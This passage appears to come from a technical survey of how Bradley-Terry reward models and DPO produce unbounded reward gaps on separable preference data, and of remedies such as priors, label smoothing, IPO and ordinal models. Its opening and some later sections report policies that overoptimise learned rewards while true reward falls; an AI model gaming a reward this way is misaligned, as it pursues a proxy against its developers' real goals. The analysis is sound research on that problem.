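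In a 2024 experiment, small language models were trained with PPO to maximize rewards from learned reward models, while a larger reward model supplied the true rewards. The true reward began to fall after a few thousand steps, even though each learned reward model was the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. Stopping reward model training early was therefore not enough to protect the policy.

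This failure occurs only when a label contradicts the true order. Labels from an AI labeller that follows a total order would instead give option 3 an infinite deficit, which at least has the right sign by the labeller's own standards. But a labeller with position bias can get a close pair wrong every time it sees the responses in a particular order. If the developer asks about that pair only once, nothing in the data corrects the mistake.

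### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the formula for π* around and treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of response y. The unknown term β log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels from every comparison. The reward gap between the winner and the loser becomes

Δ = β log[π(y_w) π_ref(y_l) / (π(y_l) π_ref(y_w))],

and training minimises the usual loss, −log σ(Δ). In DPO, a growing reward gap is therefore a movement of the policy itself. If the gap has no finite best value, neither does the policy's distance from the reference.

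Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty has less effect on the policy as preferences become deterministic. A preference probability p corresponds to a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the gap, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%.

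Suppose the penalty is strong, with β = 10, and two responses, A and B, start out equally likely. If the labeller prefers A 90% of the time, the best policy still writes B 45% of the time. This falls to 39% when the labeller prefers A 99% of the time and to 28% at 99.99%. At 100% the reward gap is infinite, so B's probability is zero for any finite β.

Azar and colleagues add that a small sample can have the same effect. If A is truly preferred to B 80% of the time, there is about a 50% chance that three labels all favour A, in which case the fitted policy gives B zero probability.

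Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model often works because the reward model is underfitted. The best-fitting rewards would be infinite, but developers regularise the model or stop training early. The rewards therefore stay finite, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit. The explanation is consistent with the common practice of training reward models for a single epoch, though Azar and colleagues do not measure how much of the success comes from underfitting. It also implies that the strength of the protection depends on the same training settings that determine the reward scale.

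Fisch and colleagues similarly point out that β in DPO can slow the policy down but cannot change where it ends up. For example, suppose a policy has one free parameter for each of two responses, which start equally likely, and the labeller always prefers A. By the same steps as in the single-pair example, gradient descent gives Δ + e^Δ = 2β²t + 1, where Δ/β is the log-odds of A over B.

| Training time t | B's probability, β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
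|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 5% | 32% |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.05% | 23% |
| 100,000 | below 10⁻³² | 0.0005% | 16% |

Every column tends to zero. With β = 10 the decline is too slow to get close to zero in any realistic amount of training, so β matters a great deal in practice even though it does not affect the limit. Theoretical work on DPO often does not address the fact that the loss may have no minimum. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), for instance, defines the DPO policy by "assuming that the empirical minimum is attained", which fails for these labels.

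### How preferred responses can become rare

The policy can rarely write A even when the reward gap between A and B is infinite, because the DPO loss depends on the ratio of their probabilities, and the policy can increase that ratio while making both responses rare. In the following example, β = 1, the reference policy gives each of the responses A, B and C a probability of one third, and C appears in no comparison.

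| A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The policy that almost never writes the preferred response has the lower loss. Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the disjoint pairs described earlier, with a separate parameter for each response. A policy reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some positive probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to text that no labeller has seen. A fixed and accurate reward model would give such text its own reward, but the DPO loss contains no term for it.

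That theorem describes which policies are optimal, but not which of them training finds. Fisch and colleagues show that training can move towards the bad ones by analysing a simple policy that chooses each word independently. Suppose its vocabulary has four words, all equally probable at the start, and it is trained on one comparison, in which "the cat sat" beats "the dog sat". The words "the" and "sat" occur in both responses and cancel out, so training only raises the score of "cat" and lowers the score of "dog" by the same amount.

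| Score of "cat" | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.0005% | 75% |

The preferred sentence becomes slightly more likely at first, then less likely than it was before training, while sentences that repeat the winning word come to dominate. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls throughout such training, and that it falls faster when the two responses are similar. Language models don't choose words independently, so real training need not produce repetition as extreme as "cat cat cat".

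A milder form occurs in practice. Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses while widening the gap between them and the rejected ones, which is called likelihood displacement. Raheja and Pochhi still list it among DPO's known failures in 2026. They say DPO tends to overfit because its formula assumes the best policy under a KL penalty, but training has no explicit term to enforce that penalty.

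### Failures that a finite estimate does not prevent

DPO can fail even when the best-fitting reward gaps are finite, so separable data cannot explain all of its failures. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) assumes unlimited comparisons from a labeller that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. DPO can still fail in this setting because the policy has too few parameters to represent the labeller's rewards.

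Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of response 1 therefore lowers the probability of response 2, which has the highest true reward. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average true reward is 1.

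Suppose β is 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true reward gap is 1, so DPO fits it by setting θ to 0.5. The policy then produces responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average true reward falls to 0.88. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2 instead, θ becomes −0.25 and the average rises to 1.09. The labeller's preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from which pairs were compared. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would not make this policy worse than the reference, because it uses the rewards of all three responses.

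Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, an AI-labeled dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% overall but fell in five of the ten subjects they list. In history, it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. Their modified method gives each response an extra reward term that the policy cannot express. With the same training data, the model trained this way reached 39.3% overall and improved on the original model in all ten subjects.

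The improvement suggests that the labels contained information that DPO had not used. It does not distinguish between the two explanations, because UltraFeedback's labels are probably separable too for a model of that size. Repeating the labels until they contradict each other could make the reward gaps finite, but it would not help a policy that cannot represent the rewards.

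## Ways to make the estimate finite

Developers can stop reward gaps from growing without limit by changing the loss, the labels or the training procedure. If a change gives the loss a finite minimiser on separable data, something other than the labels must determine the reward scale.

### A prior on the scores

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, attributes infinite estimates to maximum likelihood's assumption that every score is equally plausible before seeing the data. This assumption puts almost all the weight on enormous values. A prior distribution that favours moderate scores removes it.

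A Gaussian prior centred on zero is equivalent to a squared penalty, which statisticians also call ridge regularisation. Instead of ℓ(r), the developer maximises

ℓ(r) − λ Σ r_i²,

where λ is 1 divided by twice the prior's variance. This always has a finite maximum, because the log-likelihood cannot exceed zero and the penalty grows without limit as the scores move away from zero. It also fixes the zero point, since the penalty is smallest when the scores add up to zero.

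Suppose A beats B once. By symmetry, the best scores are Δ/2 and −Δ/2, so the penalty is λΔ²/2. Setting the slope of log σ(Δ) − λΔ²/2 to zero gives 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ, or

Δ(1 + e^Δ) = 1/λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Reward gap Δ | Fitted probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0 | Infinite | 100% |

The data are the same in every row, so the gap depends only on λ. With many comparisons, the data also affect the ratios between the gaps. If the data are completely separable, the gaps grow without limit as λ falls to zero, and their ratios approach those of the maximum-margin scores.

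### Virtual games

A developer can also add results that never happened. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One adds δ wins and δ losses between every pair of items, where δ is usually a fraction. The other adds a phantom player with a fixed score of zero and gives every item ρ wins and ρ losses against it.

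Virtual games between real items and games against a phantom item both satisfy Ford's condition. The first method puts arrows in both directions between every pair of items, and the second connects all the items through the phantom. Only the phantom fixes the zero point of the scores.

Glickman suggests choosing δ by judging how likely A is to beat B again, given only that A has beaten B once. If that probability is q, then δ = (1 − q)/(2q − 1). A q of 99% gives δ = 1/98 and a gap of 4.60, while 75% gives δ = 1/2 and a gap of 1.10.

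Newman's preferred prior is equivalent to a phantom player with ρ = 1. Under this prior, an item's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (2017), the resulting prior on scores has a variance of about 3.3. After one win, the estimated gap between the winner's and loser's scores is 1.06 with this prior and 1.35 with a Gaussian prior of the same variance, so the estimate depends on the prior's shape as well as its width.

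Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, proposes four criteria for a prior meant to rate teams fairly:

- Swapping two teams should not change it.
- Swapping wins and losses should not change it.
- Its total probability should be finite.
- Adding a team that has played nobody should not change what it implies about the others.

Independent Gaussian priors with the same variance for every team meet all four, and so does the phantom player. The flat prior behind maximum likelihood fails the third. Virtual games between every pair fail the fourth. This failure matters for reward models because developers often generate more responses than they compare. With δ = 1 and one win for A over B, the estimated gap between their scores is 0.69. Adding a response C that no labeller has compared lowers the gap to 0.51, because the virtual games against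 C pull the scores of A and B closer together.

Virtual games change the reward scale much more than the order. Yan shows that in balanced tournaments, adding ε wins in each direction ranks the items by their number of wins, whatever the value of ε. Glickman fitted all three penalties to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, and with tuned weights they gave very similar team strengths. However, those data already had a finite estimate, so the agreement is weak evidence that the penalties would give similar results on separable data.

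### Firth's penalty

David Firth proposed a penalty in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates. For a linear reward with weights w, it adds

½ log det(XᵀWX)

to the log-likelihood. The rows of X are the difference vectors, and W is a diagonal matrix containing σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) for each comparison. Its exponential is the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians derive from the Fisher information of the model.

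*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) proves that the penalised estimate is finite whenever X has full rank. As the weights go to infinity, the determinant goes to zero, so the penalty goes to minus infinity. Any positive multiple of the penalty has the same effect.

In one example, the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their basketball games that season. Ordinary software estimated the team's score relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. A standard test based on these numbers shows no evidence that the teams differ, although the Spurs had won 13 of 17 games. Firth's penalty gives every team a finite score and a usable standard error.

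For a single pair, Firth's penalty adds half a win to each side. After n wins and no losses, the estimated reward gap is log(2n + 1), or about 1.10 after one win. The penalty's weight is fixed at ½, so nobody has to choose it, but the gap still depends on it. Firth chose this value to reduce bias, not to measure how strongly a labeller prefers one response over the other.

Whelan found that the Jeffreys prior fails the fourth criterion, because adding a third team that plays nobody lowers the prior probability that two teams split a pair of games from 25% to about 22%. The prior has a more basic problem with large networks. If a linear reward has more weights than there are comparisons, X cannot have full column rank, so the determinant is zero for all weights and the penalty is undefined.

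### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the winner with a number q below 1. The loss for each comparison becomes

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ).

The smoothed loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with each comparison counted as q wins and 1 − q losses for the winner. The comparison graph therefore has arrows in both directions between every compared pair, and a tabular model always has a finite estimate. If the comparisons link all of a prompt's responses, the reward gaps among them are unique. With a neural network, smoothing still keeps the reward gap of every training pair finite, because an infinite gap would make the loss infinite.

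For a pair considered alone, the best gap is again the log-odds of the target, log(q/(1 − q)), but here the developer chooses the error rate. A target of 60%, the upper limit in *Constitutional AI*, gives a gap of 0.41, and a target of 99% gives 4.60.

Label smoothing is also equivalent to a prior. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) penalises the likelihood with a prior of the same mathematical form. If this prior is centred on equal probabilities, it adds the same fraction of a win to both sides of every comparison, as smoothing does.

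The reward scale also depends on which pairs the developer includes. If the data contain only A's win over B and B's win over C, a target of 90% makes both reward gaps 2.20. Adding A's win over C with the same target shrinks these two gaps to 1.63, as in the earlier example of a 90% majority.

Smoothing and priors also treat repeated labels differently. The table shows the gap between A and B when A wins every time.

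| Remedy | 1 win | 10 wins | 1,000 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Squared penalty, λ = 0.25 | 1.04 | 2.65 | 6.43 |
| Phantom player, ρ = 1 | 1.06 | 2.76 | 6.97 |
| Firth's penalty | 1.10 | 3.04 | 7.60 |
| Label smoothing, q = 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

A fixed prior has less influence as wins accumulate, so the estimated gaps between scores keep growing slowly. The squared penalty limits large gaps more strongly than the phantom player does, because it grows with the square of the score instead of in proportion to it. With smoothing, the gap stays the same because smoothing counts a fraction of each new win as a loss.

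### Counting ties

Recording a tie as half a win for each side adds arrows in both directions between the tied responses, but not between any others. If a labeller ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, the estimated reward gap is 0.76 between A and B and between B and C, as in the earlier example of position bias. A response that wins every comparison would still have an infinite lead.

The scale here comes from the labeller's threshold for calling a tie. A labeller that detects smaller differences would report fewer ties, and the gaps would grow, even if the responses and its preferences among them stayed the same. The value ½ is also a convention.

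### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues proposed a method that softens the labels during training instead of choosing one target in advance. After each epoch, it replaces every label y with

(1 − s) · y + s · σ(Δ),

where σ(Δ) is the model's current prediction and s is a mixing rate. In their experiments with neural networks, s was 0.7. If the model gives the winner a probability of 60% after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.72. If it already gives the winner 90%, the label falls only to 0.93.

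The idea is that common comparisons change the model before their labels have moved far towards ½, while rare comparisons barely change it and their labels move closer to ½. This would limit option 3's lead in the earlier example, where it gets an infinite lead by winning its only comparison by chance.

Zhu and colleagues state that a continuous version of the method has only one resting point, with a gap of zero and a label of ½. This does not hold when A always beats B. Suppose training changes the gap at the rate a(y − σ(Δ)) and the label at the rate s(σ(Δ) − y), where a is proportional to the learning rate and the number of labels for the pair. Then Δ/a + y/s never changes. Starting from a gap of 0 and a label of 1, both stop moving when

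Δ(1 + e^Δ) = a/s.

This is the equation for the squared penalty with λ = s/a. The gap is therefore finite, but the training speeds determine its size. A pair with a/s = 10 ends with a gap of 1.63, while a pair that is a hundred times rarer ends with a gap of 0.05.

In Zhu and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the ordinary reward models overfitted, and the policies trained on them eventually lost true reward. With iterative smoothing, the test loss fell until it levelled off, and the true reward kept rising. They also restored the best checkpoint after every epoch, which helped because a poor set of updated labels could harm the model.

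The labels in these experiments were drawn at random based on finite true rewards, so smoothing them corrected for errors due to chance. An AI labeller that follows a total order makes no such errors. Smoothing its labels would still make the learned reward gaps finite, but the experiments do not show that it would improve those gaps.

### A squared loss with a target gap

Azar and colleagues criticised direct preference optimisation for weakening the KL penalty and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a replacement. IPO maximises the average probability that a response is preferred, minus the KL penalty. This probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model have no upper limit.

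In direct preference optimisation, the winner's reward gap over the loser, Δ, is β times a log-ratio of probabilities. IPO uses the same log-ratio, h = Δ/β, and minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2β))².

The loss rises again if h exceeds its target, so the best h for a single pair is finite and equals 1/(2β). The corresponding reward gap, βh, is always ½. If A and B start equally likely and A always wins, the trained policy generates B 0.7% of the time at β = 0.1, 38% at β = 1 and 49% at β = 10. With direct preference optimisation, B's probability tends to zero at all three values of β.

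IPO also changes how gaps depend on the labels. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, the best h is (2p − 1)/(2β), so the gap for a response that always wins is only 25% larger than for one that wins 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is 2.20 for a response that wins 90% of the time and infinite for one that always wins.

Azar and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation and IPO on three responses that a labeller ranked A, B, C, using one comparison per pair and 18,000 training steps. Direct preference optimisation always converged to a policy that writes only A, whatever the value of β. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. The IPO loss reaches its minimum when h = 1/(3β) for responses next to each other in the ranking. At β = 1, a policy that starts with equal probabilities would then write A 45% of the time, B 32% and C 23%. At β = 0.1,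 it would write A 96% of the time.

These were small numerical examples, not tests on language models. They confirm that IPO has a finite solution and that β controls it. But the reward gap of ½ comes from the formula and is the same however much better the preferred response is.

### Margins and weights

Some datasets also record how strongly a labeller preferred the winner. Two common ways to use these grades do not make the estimate finite.

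Meta's developers added a margin m to the loss for Llama 2's reward model, making it −log σ(Δ − m). They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Increasing Δ always lowers this loss, so separable data still have no finite estimate.

A margin in fact makes the gaps larger. With two free scores and gradient flow from a gap of zero, a pair with margin m satisfies

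Δ + e^(Δ − m) = 2t + e^(−m).

At t = 50, margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give gaps of 4.57, 5.55, 6.54 and 7.53. The margins determine the differences between grades, but the size of all the gaps depends on training time.

The other method multiplies the loss by a weight, such as 3 for a strong preference and 1 for a weak one. A weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of the label, so the gap grows faster but does not stop growing.

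Soft labels that depend on the grade do give finite gaps, because all their targets are below 1. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the three methods against their own model of graded preferences, using two human-labelled datasets and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The last column averages the RewardBench scores from the six combinations of dataset and language model.

| Loss | Keeps the gap finite for a separable pair? | Average RewardBench score |
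|---|---|---|
| Margin | No | 75.4% |
| Weighted | No | 76.8% |
| Soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 | Yes | 73.8% |
| Ordinal model with symmetric boundaries | Yes, except in the top grade | 78.5% |

Soft labels had the lowest average RewardBench score, although they did best for one combination. A finite reward scale therefore did not by itself make the ranking more accurate. RewardBench checks only which response gets the higher reward, so these scores do not measure whether the gaps between rewards were the right size.

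### Boundaries between grades

The ordinal model of Afsharrad and colleagues assigns each grade an interval of reward gaps. The model has no finite best fit if every training pair's reward gap falls strictly inside the interval for its grade, because scaling up all the rewards and boundaries together lowers the loss.

This also applies to ties when they have their own interval. In the earlier example, where A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit perfectly if gaps below 1.5 count as ties. The scores and the boundary can then grow together without limit. Counting each tie as half a win gives a finite gap of 0.76 between adjacent scores from the same answers.

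To stop the boundaries from growing, Afsharrad and colleagues add λ times the sum of the squared boundaries to the loss. In their training runs, the boundaries kept growing when λ was 0 but settled when it was 0.1 or 1. Values of λ below 0.1 made training unstable, while values above 10 restricted the boundaries too much.

The penalty does not guarantee a finite solution in every case. An intermediate preference grade has a boundary on each side, so the reward gap Δ has a finite best value between them. The top grade has only a lower boundary, b, and its loss is −log σ(Δ − b), which is the Llama 2 loss with a learned margin. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

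If a pair in the top grade shares no responses or parameters with other pairs, its gap is still infinite. Other comparisons can keep the gap finite. For example, if A is "better" than B, B is "better" than C, and A is "significantly better" than C, the gap between A and C cannot exceed the sum of two finite gaps.

The ordinal model also made fewer and smaller mistakes on RewardBench. It ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average reward gap of 0.5 on those pairs, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 wrongly, with an average gap of 3.8. The lower count is a real improvement in ranking, but part of the fall in the average gap could come from a smaller reward scale. Dividing all the ordinary model's rewards by 7.6 would also have lowered its average gap to 0.5, without changing its rankings.

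### A Bayesian reward model

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that reads example comparisons in its prompt and adapts its preferences to them. For each new pair, it models the probability z that the first response wins with a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution's mean is σ(Δ), and a second output of the model determines how concentrated it is around that mean.

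For a pair that the first response won, the loss is

−E[log z] + (λ/N) · KL(model's distribution ‖ uniform distribution),

where N is the number of examples in the prompt. The first term rewards confidence in the winner, and the second penalises moving away from the assumption that every z is equally likely.

They prove that if the mean and concentration can vary freely for each pair, this loss has a single minimiser and both values are finite. At the minimum, the reward gap is

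Δ = log(1 + N/λ).

This is also the gap that Glickman's virtual games give after one win, with δ = λ/N. At λ = 1, the gap is 0.69 with one example in the prompt (N = 1) and 2.83 with sixteen (N = 16). At λ = 0.1, it is 2.40 and 5.08. The developers chose how quickly the gap should grow with N. A larger N does not mean that anyone has judged this pair more often, because the examples come from other prompts.

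Adding examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on RM-Bench, another test for reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8%. This shows that the model can learn from those examples, but accuracy again measures only how it orders responses. The theorem is better evidence about scale because it shows that λ and N determine the largest reward gap worth learning.

### Penalties on sums, parameters and outputs

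*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, the 2025 study that tracked growing distances between hidden states, also proposed a penalty that pushes the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero. The penalty does not limit the gap between the two rewards in a pair, because c and −c add up to zero for any c, while the loss −log σ(2c) keeps falling as c grows. In a tabular model whose scores start at zero, gradient descent already keeps the sum of the two rewards at zero, so the penalty has no effect.

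The penalty can keep the reward gaps finite when a response appears in several pairs. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. If the rewards in each pair add up to zero, A and C both have the opposite reward to B, so they are equal, and B cannot be both below A and above C. If the two pairs appear in different combinations from batch to batch, some batches must therefore have a non-zero sum, which the penalty discourages. The penalty does not keep the gaps finite in the many preference datasets that have only one pair per prompt.

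Penalizing the square of each reward separately would work in both cases. For rewards of c and −c, the penalty is proportional to c², so it grows with the gap between them.

Weight decay, in the form of a squared penalty on a network's parameters, also gives a finite minimiser if the rewards change continuously with the parameters. The loss cannot fall below zero, so when the parameters are very large, the penalty exceeds any possible reduction in the loss. In a network, though, the penalty affects some reward gaps more than others, depending on how far the parameters must move to produce each one. Decay also has little effect in a single epoch, as estimated earlier. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models with weight decay for eight epochs and found no improvement.

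A developer can also bound the reward, for example by setting it to B · tanh(u), where u is the network's raw output. All rewards then lie between −B and B. The reward gap for a separable pair approaches 2B but never reaches it, so the raw outputs still have no finite best values. Every unrelated pair with a consistent label tends towards this same gap.

Bounds also matter for pessimistic maximum likelihood, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. The allowance is larger for items that labellers have rarely compared. The method's guarantee assumes that the rewards are bounded. Without a bound, an item that won its only comparison can have an infinite estimate, and subtracting a finite allowance leaves it infinite. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues with 10 and 20 options, the pessimistic method failed in much the same way as ordinary maximum likelihood.

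Early stopping does not change the loss, so there is still no finite minimiser. For a single pair under gradient flow, stopping at about t = 16 gives the same gap as a squared penalty with λ = 0.01. But training with the penalty converges to that gap, while the result of early stopping depends on the stopping time, optimiser and learning rate.

### Choosing the strength of a remedy

Glickman recommends cross-validation for choosing a penalty weight. The developer fits the model with several weights, leaving out part of the data each time, and keeps the weight that best predicts the results left out. The developer must score these predictions by the likelihood without the penalty.

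Choosing the penalty weight on held-out comparisons cannot recover a missing reward scale from a labeller that follows a total order. If the held-out comparisons repeat pairs from the training data, every label agrees with the fitted order, so larger reward gaps always improve the predictions and the weakest penalty scores best. If the held-out pairs are new, the reward model's ranking mistakes can make a finite scale predict best, but that scale reflects how well the model generalises rather than how strongly the labeller prefers one response. Glickman also warns that small or highly separated datasets may not contain enough information to choose a stable weight.

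A developer should also consider whether repeated labels are independent evidence. If 1,000 people independently prefer A, that is much stronger evidence than one person's choice, and a prior lets the reward gap grow with the number of labels. If one deterministic AI labeller gives the same answer ten times, the last nine answers add no evidence, but a squared penalty with λ = 0.25 would still let them raise the gap from 1.04 to 2.65. Label smoothing avoids this error, but it would also give the same gap for one person's choice as for 1,000 people's.

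On separable data, the comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, so under each remedy the scale depends on a choice by the developer, such as a penalty weight, a target or a stopping time. That choice also affects the policy. Suppose A beats B in the only comparison, the reference policy writes them equally often, and β is 2. The best policy then writes A 69% of the time if λ = 0.1 and 93% of the time if λ = 0.001, even though the data is the same.
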